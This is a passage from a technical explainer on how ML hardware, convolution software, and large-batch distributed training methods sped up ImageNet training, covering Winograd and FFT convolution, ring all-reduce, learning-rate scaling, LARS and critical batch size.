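Chip performance grows more slowly when the number format stays the same. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 36% a year. That gives a 22-fold increase over ten years, compared with 110-fold at 1.6 times a year. New number formats and matrix units probably account for most of the difference.

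These gains were uneven. Peak speed at 16 bits rose sixfold in one year from the P100 to the V100, when NVIDIA added matrix units. From the H100 to Rubin, it rose fourfold in four years. Much of the recent progress has been at lower precision, and Rubin is almost nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. Epoch AI thinks developers had made most of the easy gains from lowering precision by 2025, since there is little room to go below 4 bits.

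Chips have also become more expensive. Epoch AI puts the release price of NVIDIA's leading chip at $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. The H100 still performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, a doubling every year and a half. Epoch AI gives a slower trend since the early 2010s, with a doubling every 2.5 years, but that figure may not include the full benefit of number formats that use fewer bits.

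Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At the central estimate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave this figure in November 2026. The estimate is based on only 12 quarters of sales. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

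This estimate multiplies peak speeds from datasheets by the number of bits in each format. Rubin scores more than twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, so anyone training a convolutional network with 16-bit numbers would get less than half the performance that Rubin's best score implies.

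## How much did better software on each chip contribute?

Better software has made the same convolutional network train roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast on the same chip, mostly within a year or two of the chip's release. The gain came from computing convolutions faster, moving less data, loading images faster and reducing the delays between steps.

### Direct convolution and matrix products

Convolutional layers take up most of the training time. *Performance Analysis of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that they took 86% to 94% of it for AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and OverFeat, measured on an NVIDIA K40.

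Direct convolution computes each weighted sum straight from the stored input. It needs no extra memory, but programmers have to write many specialised versions to make it fast for different layer shapes. Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet2, which works this way, performs well with large batches but poorly with batches of 64 images or fewer (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, *cuDNN*, 2014).

The Caffe framework (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) computes each layer as a product of two matrices, so it can use routines that specialists have already tuned. This takes more memory, because the input matrix stores every window in full and neighbouring windows overlap. With 3 by 3 filters moving one pixel at a time, each input value appears in up to nine windows. In VGG's second layer, this turns 12.8 megabytes of input per image into 116 megabytes.

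NVIDIA's cuDNN library also uses matrix multiplication, but it never stores the whole matrix, instead assembling small pieces in fast on-chip memory just before multiplying them. Chetlur and colleagues tested it on a K40 at various batch sizes. Averaged over five layers, it was 1.0 to 1.41 times as fast as Caffe and 0.8 to 2.25 times as fast as cuda-convnet2. Adding cuDNN to Caffe cut the training time of Caffe's version of AlexNet by 26%.

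### Fourier transforms

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. In this form, convolution becomes multiplication. The program transforms the input and the filter, multiplies matching entries and transforms the result back. For maps of n by n and filters of k by k, the number of multiplications is roughly proportional to:

direct: images × input channels × filters × n² × k²

Fourier: images × input channels × filters × n², plus the cost of the transforms

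*Fast Training of Convolutional Networks through FFTs* (Mathieu, Henaff and LeCun, 2013) computed convolutions using Fourier transforms and reused each transformed feature map many times, which limited the computation spent on the transforms. With this method, filter size drops out of the main term in the operation count, so large filters benefit most.

*Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) compared this Fourier method with the first version of cuDNN on a K40. One test layer applied 128 filters of 9 by 9 to 128 maps of 32 by 32, for a batch of 128 images. Direct computation needs 98 billion multiply-adds, which would take 46 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. cuDNN took 131 milliseconds and the Fourier method took 18.

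Small filters gain less from the Fourier method because the program has to pad them with zeros to the size of the input. For 3 by 3 filters, the method was usually slower than cuDNN and at best 1.84 times as fast. At best, it was 5.3 times as fast for 5 by 5 filters and 23.5 times as fast for 13 by 13. These tests used NVIDIA's general Fourier library. Vasilache and colleagues also wrote their own library, fbfft, which made 3 by 3 convolutions about 1.5 times as fast as NVIDIA's did.

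The gain on a real network was modest. AlexNet's convolutional layers took 284 milliseconds with NVIDIA's Fourier library, 469 with cuDNN and 307 with cuda-convnet2. The Fourier run still used cuDNN for the first layer, where the filters move four pixels at a time.

### Winograd's method

VGG and the ResNets mostly use filters too small for Fourier transforms to help much. *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lavin and Gray, 2015) instead uses a method that the mathematician Shmuel Winograd had published by 1980, which replaces some multiplications with additions.

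The one-dimensional case shows how it works. A filter with three weights, g0 to g2, fits over four inputs, d0 to d3, in two positions. Computing both outputs directly takes six multiplications:

first output = d0 × g0 + d1 × g1 + d2 × g2

second output = d1 × g0 + d2 × g1 + d3 × g2

Winograd's method needs only four products:

m1 = (d0 − d2) × g0

m2 = (d1 + d2) × (g0 + g1 + g2) / 2

m3 = (d2 − d1) × (g0 − g1 + g2) / 2

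m4 = (d1 − d3) × g2

first output = m1 + m2 + m3

second output = m2 − m3 − m4

For inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 and weights 2, 4, 6, the four products are −4, 30, 2 and −18. The outputs are 28 and 46, the same as direct computation gives. The sums of weights do not count towards the four multiplications because the program computes them once per filter and reuses them across the image.

Applying the method in both dimensions gives a 2 by 2 tile of outputs from a 4 by 4 tile of inputs:

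directly: 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 multiplications

with Winograd's method: 4 × 4 = 16 multiplications

This is a reduction by a factor of 2.25, but the program must also perform 32 additions to prepare each input tile, 28 operations to prepare each filter and 24 additions to finish each output tile. This extra work is small in most layers because every filter uses the same prepared input tiles, and the program adds up the input channels before the finishing step. With 256 input channels and 256 filters, preparing the inputs and finishing the outputs adds 1.4% to the work. In VGG's first layer, which has three input channels, it adds 53%, and this was the only layer in which cuDNN was faster than Lavin and Gray's code.

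With 32-bit numbers, rounding error depends on the tile size. The 2 by 2 version was more accurate than direct convolution. A 4 by 4 output tile cuts the multiplications from 144 to 36, but its largest errors were three to seven times those of direct convolution. With 16-bit inputs, all the methods were equally accurate.

Lavin and Gray timed the 2 by 2 version on the forward pass of VGG-19's convolutional layers, using a Titan X. With 64 images per batch, it took 266 milliseconds, against 394 for cuDNN's third version, a speedup of 1.48. With a single image, the speedup was 2.26. With eight images it reached 7.3, but only because cuDNN selected its Fourier method, which was very slow at that batch size. They thought this selection was probably a bug.

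At 64 images per batch, the Titan X did the equivalent of 9.4 trillion FLOP/s of direct convolution, above its peak of 7.0 trillion, because the software avoided more than half of the multiplications. Estimates of utilisation based on the number of connections can therefore overstate how busy a chip is.

### Which method is fastest for each filter size

| Method | Example | Where it does best |
|---|---|---|
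| Direct | cuda-convnet2 | Batches in multiples of 128 |
| Matrix product | Caffe, cuDNN | 1 × 1 filters, strides above one and, without Winograd's method, most filters smaller than 7 × 7 |
| Fourier | fbfft | Filters larger than 7 × 7 with a stride of one |
| Winograd | Lavin and Gray's code | 3 × 3 filters |

The 7 by 7 boundary comes from one test layer that Li and colleagues ran on a K40, and it would differ for other layers and chips. cuDNN was 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as fbfft below that size, but fbfft was up to 19 times as fast above it. The quality of the code also mattered. Of the seven programs they compared, fbfft was the fastest overall, while Theano-fft, which also uses Fourier transforms, was the slowest in many tests.

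Libraries now include several methods for computing convolutions and choose one for each layer. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) counts roughly ten for the forward pass in cuDNN 7.6.

ResNet-50 benefits less from these methods than VGG. In a typical bottleneck block, the 3 by 3 layer does 53% of the arithmetic. The other two layers use 1 by 1 filters, for which neither Fourier transforms nor Winograd's method saves any multiplications. The 2 by 2 version of Winograd's method could therefore remove at most 29% of the block's multiplications.

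### Less memory traffic and less waiting

Later gains came largely from speeding up the steps around the convolutions. A GPU normally runs each step as a separate small program called a kernel, which is unrelated to the filters that are also called kernels. Each kernel writes its results to memory, and the next one reads them back. Kernel fusion combines several steps into one kernel, so the intermediate results stay on the chip.

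ResNet-50's first layer produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 values for each image. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the maps for a batch of 256 images take up 411 megabytes. Writing them to memory and reading them back takes 0.9 milliseconds on a V100, even at full bandwidth. Fusing the rescaling step with the non-linear function that follows it avoids one such write and read, and ResNet-50 has about 50 places where the two steps can be fused.

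Training speed also depends on memory layout. Software often stored each channel as a separate picture, but the V100's matrix units work best when all the channels of one pixel are next to each other. With the older layout, the software has to rearrange the data before and after each convolution. In *New Optimizations To Accelerate Deep Learning Training on NVIDIA GPUs* (2018), NVIDIA reported that the newer layout and fused rescaling together made an object detector train over 20% faster on eight V100s.

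Compilers such as Google's XLA can combine steps into fused kernels, so programmers do not have to write each one by hand. NVIDIA cited speedups of up to threefold on Google's internal models, though XLA was still experimental in 2018.

NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs let the CPU launch a whole sequence of kernels at once instead of one at a time. NVIDIA used them in all its MLPerf entries in the first round of 2021.

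With small batches of 32 images, ResNet-50's training speed on one V100 rose from 660 to 1,060 images per second between NVIDIA's September and November 2018 releases of MXNet, another framework. NVIDIA credited fusing kernels, synchronising with the CPU less often, and updating the weights of several layers in one kernel.

### Faster image loading

The CPU usually has to decode, crop and sometimes flip each photograph before the GPU can use it. NVIDIA's DGX-1 server has 40 CPU cores and eight V100 GPUs. By 2018 those GPUs could train ResNet-50 at 7,850 images per second, so each core would have to prepare an image about every five milliseconds to keep up.

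NVIDIA's DALI library moves this work to the GPU. Another library, FFCV, speeds it up without new hardware, partly by compiling the image alterations into fast machine code, according to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022). *FFCV* (2023) notes that faster loading helps less when a very large model takes up most of the training time.

In September 2018, NVIDIA reported that one V100 could train ResNet-50 in just under 24 hours, at 1,350 images per second. It credited new methods for preparing images and arranging data in memory, but did not separate their effects.

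### The same network on the same chip

Soumith Chintala, a researcher at Facebook, kept a public list called *convnet benchmarks*, which included timings for AlexNet on a Titan X with 128 images per batch. An early copy gives 231 milliseconds per batch for the second version of cuDNN, and a later copy gives 96 for the third. Ecosyste.ms' copy gives 81 for the fourth version, released in early 2016, a 2.9-fold speedup over the second in about a year.

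However, cuDNN's second version was far from the fastest software available. The early copy also lists 177 milliseconds for cuda-convnet2, 136 for fbfft and 109 for code from the start-up Nervana. Switching from Nervana's code to cuDNN's fourth version would have given only a 1.35-fold speedup. Separate timings in Caffe2's *Python API* documentation show that moving from cuDNN's third version to its fourth sped up AlexNet 1.20-fold and VGG 1.18-fold, close to Chintala's 1.19-fold for AlexNet.

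For ResNet-50, most of the evidence comes from NVIDIA. In May 2018, NVIDIA reported that a server with eight V100s had gone from 4,200 to 7,850 images per second in a year, a 1.9-fold gain. Other users did not get this speed immediately. In the forum thread *Surprisingly low training performance on volta V100*, one participant measured about 680 images per second on a single V100 with the standard version of MXNet, while NVIDIA's tuned version reached 1,075. By June 2020, NVIDIA listed 1,300 images per second for one V100 using TensorFlow, slightly below its best figure from 2018. The gains seem to have levelled off, although the frameworks differ.

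The A100 followed a similar pattern. In its account of the 2022 MLPerf round, NVIDIA reported that training ResNet-50 took 218 A100-minutes and was 1.46 times as fast as in 2020, which implies about 318 A100-minutes in 2020. The figure had already fallen to 219 A100-minutes by the first round of 2021, so nearly all of the gain came in the first year. NVIDIA credits "algorithms" as well as system software and libraries, so some of the gain may come from changes to the training method.

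Mattson and colleagues compared the first two MLPerf rounds, held six months apart, and found that the best results for 16 chips improved 1.3-fold on average across five benchmarks. The hardware was unchanged, and several accuracy targets had gone up. Some of the gain came from rule changes, such as allowing a different way of updating the weights in large ResNet batches. NVIDIA attributed speedups of up to 1.75-fold per epoch over roughly the same period to software. This figure excludes any change in the number of epochs, but it is the best case rather than an average.

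### Separating software from hardware

Engineers tune each library to particular chips, so the contributions of software and hardware are hard to separate. Chetlur and colleagues used cuDNN to run the same five layers on two chips. The library reached 23% to 35% of peak speed on the K40 and 30% to 51% on the newer GTX 980. The GTX 980's peak speed is only 15% higher, but it ran the layers 47% to 85% faster. Either the newer chip was easier to use fully or cuDNN suited it better.

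Testing old and new software on both an old and a new chip separates the gains from software and hardware more cleanly. Justin Johnson, then at Stanford, did this in *cnn-benchmarks*, a copy of which is on Ecosyste.ms. The times below are in milliseconds per batch for one network, probably GoogLeNet.

| Software | Titan X, 2015 | Titan X, 2016 | Speedup from the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cuDNN | 232 | 143 | 1.6 |
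| cuDNN 5.1 | 62 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Speedup from software | 3.7 | 3.7 | |

Here the chip contributed a 1.6-fold speedup and the software 3.7-fold, which multiply to 5.9-fold. The software figure is probably too high as a measure of progress, because code faster than the version without cuDNN was already available in 2015.

Software speedups on successive chips cannot be multiplied, because engineers have to tune the software again for each chip. Multiplying the speedups on the Titan X, V100 and A100 would give a 7.8-fold gain, which would raise AlexNet's 31% utilisation to well over 100%. The A100's actual utilisation on ResNet-50 was about the same as AlexNet's.

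## How can hundreds of chips train one network without losing accuracy?

A Facebook team trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour with 256 GPUs. Training on eight of the same GPUs took 29 hours and gave almost exactly the same accuracy. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team did this with ordinary data parallelism and careful control of the learning rate. They used 32 times as many chips and trained 29 times as fast, so they lost only about 10% of the potential speedup.

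Adding chips usually means using larger batches, and batch size is the main limit on this approach. The Facebook team's networks became less accurate when batches exceeded about 8,000 images. Later methods raised the limit but did not remove it.

### One update on 256 chips

Every chip starts with an identical copy of the network. Each update then takes four steps:

1. Each chip takes 32 different images, so the whole batch has 256 × 32 = 8,192.
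2. Each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its own images, which gives it a gradient for every weight.
3. The chips add up their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which leaves every chip with the same totals.
4. Each chip makes the same update to its weights, so the copies stay identical.

This is synchronous training, as in Krizhevsky's eight-chip system.

The simplest way to add up the gradients is to send them all to one chip, but its link would then have to carry 255 sets of gradients. Ring all-reduce spreads the load evenly. The N chips form a ring, and each divides its gradients into N pieces. At each step, every chip sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own values to it. After N − 1 steps, each chip holds the complete total for one piece. The chips then pass the finished pieces around the ring in another N − 1 steps. Each step moves 1/N of the gradients,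 so:

data each chip sends = 2 × (N − 1)/N × size of the gradients

Each chip sends and receives 1.5 times the size of the gradients in a ring of four chips and 1.99 times in a ring of 256, so the amount hardly grows as the ring gets longer. However, the number of steps does grow, and each step adds a short delay.

Goyal and colleagues reduced the number of steps in two ways. Each server first summed the gradients from its own eight GPUs, so only 32 servers had to exchange data over the network. A ring of 32 would still take 62 steps. Instead, they had each server swap half its data with one partner, then a quarter with another, and so on, and then repeat the swaps in reverse order to share the totals. This moves the same amount of data in 10 steps, and was three times as fast as the ring on 32 servers.

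### How long the exchange takes

ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so its gradients take up 102 megabytes at four bytes each. VGG-16 has 138 million weights and 552 megabytes of gradients. The Facebook servers had network links of 50 gigabits, or 6.25 gigabytes, per second. With 32 servers and links running at full speed, the times are:

ResNet-50: 2 × 31/32 × 102 = 198 megabytes, or 32 milliseconds

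VGG-16: 2 × 31/32 × 552 = 1,070 megabytes, or 171 milliseconds

ResNet-50's backward pass took 120 milliseconds on each GPU. Most of the gradient exchange can happen during that time, because the servers can begin adding up the last layers' gradients while the GPUs are still working on earlier layers. When Goyal and colleagues went from 8 GPUs to 352, the time per update rose by only 12%.

VGG-16 sends 5.4 times as much data as ResNet-50 but does only about 3.8 times as much arithmetic. At the same utilisation, its exchange would take 38% as long as its backward pass, compared with 26% for ResNet-50. Winograd's method would widen this gap, because it speeds up VGG more than ResNet-50. AlexNet is much worse than either, since its exchange would take about 76 milliseconds and its backward pass only about 21.

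### Why the batch has to grow

If the Facebook team had divided a batch of 256 images among 256 GPUs, each GPU would have had one image, and its backward pass would have taken about 4 milliseconds at full efficiency. The gradient exchange would still have taken 32 milliseconds. To keep the chips busy, engineers usually fix the number of images per chip and let the batch grow as they add chips.

If the number of epochs stays the same, a larger batch means fewer updates:

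updates = epochs × training images / batch size

| Batch size | Updates in 90 epochs of ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 256 | 450,410 |
| 8,192 | 14,075 |
| 81,920 | 1,408 |

Training compute is the same in all three cases. But with a batch of 81,920, a size used in later speed records, each update has to make as much progress as 320 updates with a batch of 256.

### The linear scaling rule

One way to make up for fewer updates is to make each one larger. Goyal and colleagues did this with the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch becomes k times larger. Krizhevsky had used the same rule in 2014.

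To see why this might work, let g1 to gk be the average gradients of k successive small batches. Let r be the learning rate for small batches and R the rate for one large batch made up of the same images. Ignoring momentum, which carries over part of each update into the next, the weights change by:

k small updates: −r × (g1 + g2 + … + gk)

one large update: −R × (g1 + g2 + … + gk) / k

The two are equal if R = k × r and the gradients are the same. The gradients are not exactly the same, because each small update changes the weights before the next gradient is computed, while all the gradients in the large batch are computed from the same weights. The rule therefore assumes that gradients change little over k updates.

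This assumption fails at the start of training, when the network is changing quickly. The solution is to start with a low learning rate, which is called warm-up. The Facebook team used a rate of 0.1 for batches of 256, so the rule gave 3.2 for batches of 8,192. Without warm-up, the larger batch had a top-1 error of 24.84%, against 23.60% for the small one. Training at 0.1 for five epochs and then jumping to 3.2 gave an even higher error of 25.88%. Raising the rate a little at every update over the first five epochs brought the error down to 23.74%, which differs from the small batch's error by no more than the usual variation between runs.

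The assumption also fails when k is too large. The table shows errors after 90 epochs, with gradual warm-up for batches above 256. The errors for the two largest batches are calculated from accuracies that You, Zhang and colleagues (2017) list in *ImageNet Training in Minutes*.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Updates | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 450,410 | 23.60% |
| 512 | 0.2 | 225,205 | 23.48% |
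| 1,024 | 0.4 | 112,603 | 23.53% |
| 2,048 | 0.8 | 56,301 | 23.49% |
| 4,096 | 1.6 | 28,151 | 23.56% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | 14,075 | 23.74% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 | 7,038 | 24.79% |
| 32,768 | 12.8 | 3,519 | 27.6% |
| 65,536 | 25.6 | 1,759 | 34.0% |

Error stayed nearly flat up to a batch size of 8,192 and then rose quickly. Training failed completely beyond 65,536. The team simulated the batches above about 12,000 on a single server by adding up gradients over several passes, so these runs tested accuracy but not speed. The limit was about the same on a version of ImageNet with about five times as many images.

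ResNet-50 rescales its signals in a step called batch normalisation, which uses their average and spread across a group of images. Goyal and colleagues always computed these over the 32 images on one GPU, because a larger group would have changed what the network was being trained to do. They also set the last scaling factor in each block to zero at the start of training, so that every block began by passing its input through the shortcut unchanged. With batches of 8,192 images, starting at zero reduced the error from 24.11% to 23.74%.

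### The square-root rule

When Krizhevsky made the batch k times as large, he multiplied the learning rate by k. This worked better in his experiments than multiplying it by √k, though he noted that it eventually broke down for larger batches. In theory, he should have used √k, because averaging over k times as many images reduces the random variation in the gradient by a factor of √k. Multiplying the learning rate by √k would therefore have kept the random part of each update the same size.

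The Facebook team tested both rules with batches of 8,192, where k is 32. The linear rule gave an error of 23.74%. The square-root rule, which sets the learning rate to about 0.57, gave 26.22%, and leaving the rate at 0.1 gave 41.67%. The square-root rule probably did worse than the linear rule because it makes too little progress in a fixed number of epochs. It makes each update 5.7 times larger, but there are only 1/32 as many updates, so the weights would move only 18% as far if the gradients stayed the same.

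The linear rule is not always better. Many language models are trained with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and for Adam the theory supports a square-root rule. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for one language model grew as the batch size to the power of 0.56, which is closer to the square-root rule (a power of 0.5) than to the linear rule (a power of 1).

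### A separate learning rate for each layer

The linear rule worked much less well for AlexNet. In *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017), You, Gitman and Ginsburg found that accuracy fell from about 58% with small batches to 53.1% with batches of 4,096 and 44.8% with 8,192. Training failed before they could raise the learning rate as far as the rule required. Adding batch normalisation to the network cut the accuracy loss at 8,192 from about 14 percentage points to 2.2.

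They traced the remaining difficulty to differences between layers. The length of a layer's weights, treated as one long list of numbers, is the square root of the sum of their squares. In AlexNet with batch normalisation, this was 5.76 times the length of the gradient in the first convolutional layer after one update, and 1,345 times in the first fully connected layer. With a learning rate of 0.3, one update changes the weights by:

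first convolutional layer: 0.3 / 5.76 = 5.2% of their length

first fully connected layer: 0.3 / 1,345 = 0.02% of their length

A single learning rate can therefore be dangerously high for one layer and too low for another. Layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS) gives each layer its own rate:

layer's rate = η × length of weights / (length of gradient + β × length of weights)

Here β is the weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero, and η is a constant set to 0.001. The program multiplies each layer's rate by a global learning rate that is the same for every layer. If weight decay is negligible, the length of the gradient cancels out of the update. With a global rate of 14, which the team used for batches of 8,192, each new gradient then changes every layer's weights by about 14 × 0.001 = 1.4% of their length.

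AlexNet with batch normalisation, trained using LARS, reached 60.1% accuracy at a batch size of 8,192, almost the same as the 60.2% it reached with small batches. At 32,768 it fell to 57.8%, but training for 200 epochs instead of 100 brought it back to 59.9%. This suggests that accuracy had fallen mostly because the network received too few updates. According to the LARS paper's abstract, ResNet-50 can use batches of 32,768 without losing accuracy, but the paper's results show a drop from 73.0% to 72.3%.

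*ImageNet Training in Minutes*, which Yang You wrote with a different team, gave stronger evidence for ResNet-50. With more varied training images, accuracy was 75.3% with batches of 256, 75.4% with 32,768 and 73.2% with 65,536. AlexNet with batch normalisation reached 60.2% with small batches but only 58.5% with batches of 32,768. The paper reports no loss for AlexNet, but this is misleading because it compares the 58.5% with the 58.3% for the version without batch normalisation.

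LARS became the standard method for large-batch training of ResNet-50 in the MLPerf contest, whose rules allowed only one alternative, but it may not have been necessary. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 with batches of 32,768 using Nesterov momentum, a standard method from 1983 that uses one learning rate for all layers. Over 50 runs of 2,512 updates each, median accuracy was 75.97%, the same as with LARS. To achieve this, they had to retune the whole training recipe, and they copied several small tricks from the LARS version. Much of the apparent advantage of LARS probably came from those tricks and from years of tuning by contestants.

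### The gradient noise scale

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains the limit on batch size in terms of noise. The gradient from one batch estimates the true gradient over all possible training images. This estimate is noisy when the batch is small, so adding images helps a great deal, but once the estimate is accurate, more images change it very little.

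They measure this with the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form:

noise scale = variance of the gradient between images, summed over all weights / squared length of the true gradient

If each update uses the best possible learning rate, the expected progress is:

progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

With a noise scale of 10,000, each update makes 9% of the maximum progress with a batch of 1,000, 50% with a batch of 10,000 and 91% with a batch of 100,000. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 takes ten times as much arithmetic per update for 1.8 times the progress.

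Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of updates and the number of images processed:

(updates / minimum updates − 1) × (images / minimum images − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the minimum number of images divided by the minimum number of updates. The table follows from these two definitions.

| Batch size | Updates needed | Images processed |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of critical | 11 times the minimum | 1.1 times the minimum |
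| Critical | 2 times the minimum | 2 times the minimum |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 times the minimum | 11 times the minimum |

With enough chips, the number of updates determines the training time, and the number of images processed determines the compute. Training at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum compute and takes at least twice the minimum time.

McCandlish and colleagues compared the noise scale with the critical batch size on tasks from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, although its derivation makes some unrealistic assumptions. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the noise scale ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 during the main part of training, and the measured critical batch size was about 15,000. The noise scale tends to rise during training because the true gradient shrinks as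 the network improves, while the differences between images remain.

This seems to conflict with the Facebook results. If the critical size is 15,000, training with a batch of 8,192 should take about 50% more images than training with a batch of 256 to reach the same point, but Goyal and colleagues used 90 epochs for both and found no meaningful difference. One possible explanation is that training with the small batch did not need all 90 epochs. The critical size also depends on the training method, and McCandlish and colleagues did not use LARS.

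Later results for ResNet-50 fit a higher critical batch size. According to Nado and colleagues, the best published runs reached 75.9% accuracy in 64 epochs with batches of 32,768 and in 88 epochs with batches of 65,536. Doubling the batch size cut the number of updates by about 31% but raised the compute by 38%. The trade-off formula fits both runs if the critical size is about 55,000 and the minimum is 40 epochs. Two runs are too few to test the formula, but well-tuned runs with smaller batches do need about that many epochs, 35 to 45.

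### Measuring the limit directly

In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 networks across 35 combinations of network, dataset and training method. They counted the updates needed to reach a set error at each batch size. For every batch size, they searched again for the best learning rate and other settings, usually with 100 trials.

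They found the same three regions in every case:

| Region | Effect of doubling the batch | Where the region ended |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect scaling | Halves the number of updates | Between 16 and 8,192 |
| Diminishing returns | Reduces updates by less than half | Between about 512 and 65,536 |
| No benefit | Leaves the number of updates unchanged | – |

*Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training (2020)* reports the same pattern, including in networks with most of their weights removed.

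The largest useful batch size depended strongly on the network. ResNet-50 continued to benefit at much larger batch sizes than VGG-11, which has neither shortcuts nor batch normalisation. VGG networks are harder to spread over many chips because they exchange more gradients relative to the arithmetic they do and benefit less from large batches.

The batch size at which perfect scaling ended also depended on the training method. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was 16 with plain gradient updates and 256 with Nesterov momentum. The size of the dataset had no consistent effect on it.

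These measurements broadly agree with the noise-scale theory, which also predicts near-perfect scaling at first and almost no benefit at very large sizes. The theory is more practical because researchers can estimate the noise scale from a single run, whereas Shallue and colleagues had to train many networks at every batch size to find the limit. But their results are more reliable for any particular network. They also found no simple rule for setting the learning rate, as neither the linear nor the square-root rule held across all their tests.

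### Do large batches generalise worse?

A network generalises well if it does nearly as well on new images as on its training images. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) argued that large batches make networks generalise worse. They trained six networks on small datasets, with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was usually similar, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with the large batches.

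"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" proposed that large batches reduce accuracy because they lead to "sharp" minima, where a small change in the weights greatly increases the error. It suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the network out of sharp minima and towards flatter ones. On the paper's measure of sharpness, a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 9 with small batches and 925 with large ones. Flat minima should generalise better because the error on new images differs slightly from the error on training images, and a flat minimum is less sensitive to the difference.

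Other researchers questioned both the explanation and the experiments. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rewriting a network's weights can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network does. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the gap largely to large batches getting fewer updates. With enough updates, a higher learning rate and normalisation over small groups of images, its large-batch networks matched or beat the small-batch ones, though the largest batch was only 4,096. Shallue and colleagues point out that Keskar and colleagues had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, which could have disadvantaged the large batches.

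On ImageNet, the evidence suggests a problem with training rather than generalisation. When the Facebook team left out warm-up, training error rose by about 2.1 percentage points and validation error by 1.2. Worse generalisation should have raised validation error more than training error. You, Gitman and Ginsburg likewise found that the gap between AlexNet's training and test results was about the same with batches of 256 and 8,192.

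The way researchers set up a comparison can also decide its outcome. Shallue and colleagues found that networks trained with small batches did better when all networks trained for the same number of epochs, because they got more updates. When the number of updates was the same instead, networks trained with large batches did better because they processed more images. When the team trained small networks until accuracy almost stopped improving, batch size made very little difference.

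Noise from small batches may still help prevent overfitting. With batches above 16,384, ResNet-50 reached the target error of 25% only when Shallue and colleagues added label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of its answers. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point with large batches and had no visible effect with small ones. Large batches therefore need more careful tuning, but there is little evidence that they necessarily make a network less accurate.

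### Recent work on the critical batch size

Most research on the subject now concerns language models, which learn from tokens (short pieces of text) instead of images. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, at different points in training. They copied a partly trained model several times, trained each copy on another 2 billion tokens with a different batch size, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably increase the error.

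The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The two models gave similar results. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the larger model it did not follow the same pattern over time. This is a serious problem for using it to choose a batch size, at least for language models trained with Adam, which the original theory did not cover.

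Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch that started small, and they doubled it two times as the critical batch size rose. This run needed 43% fewer updates than the original and ended with a slightly lower error.

Other recent studies suggest that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the relation between batch size and the number of updates changes with the number of tokens but hardly at all with the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier estimate that the critical size grows as the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47, so 100 times as much text would allow a batch about nine times as large. It is unclear whether this applies to convolutional networks, which usually train on the same images many times.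 The Facebook team saw no clear increase in the limit with five times as many images.

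## How did ImageNet training fall from an hour to under a minute?

The time to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from one hour in June 2017 to 74.7 seconds in March 2019 and about 24 seconds in 2021. At first, teams mainly used more chips. Facebook's one-hour run used 256 P100s. Five months later, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda, 2017) reported training in 15 minutes on 1,024 of the same chips. Both runs used about 256 chip-hours.

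The next large gain came mostly from faster chips. In *Yet Another Accelerated SGD*, Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues (2019) cut training to 74.7 seconds, using only 42 chip-hours. They had twice as many chips as Akiba's team had used in its 15-minute run, and each chip trained six times as fast. Their chips were V100s computing with 16-bit numbers, while Akiba's were P100s computing mostly with 32-bit numbers.

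The table lists the main fast runs, not all of which were records.

| Date | Team | Chips | Batch size | Time | Top-1 accuracy | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Facebook | 256 P100 | 8,192 | 1 hour | 76.3% | 256 |
| Nov 2017 | SURFsara and Intel | 1,536 Xeon Phi | 49,152 | 28 minutes | 74.6% | 717 |
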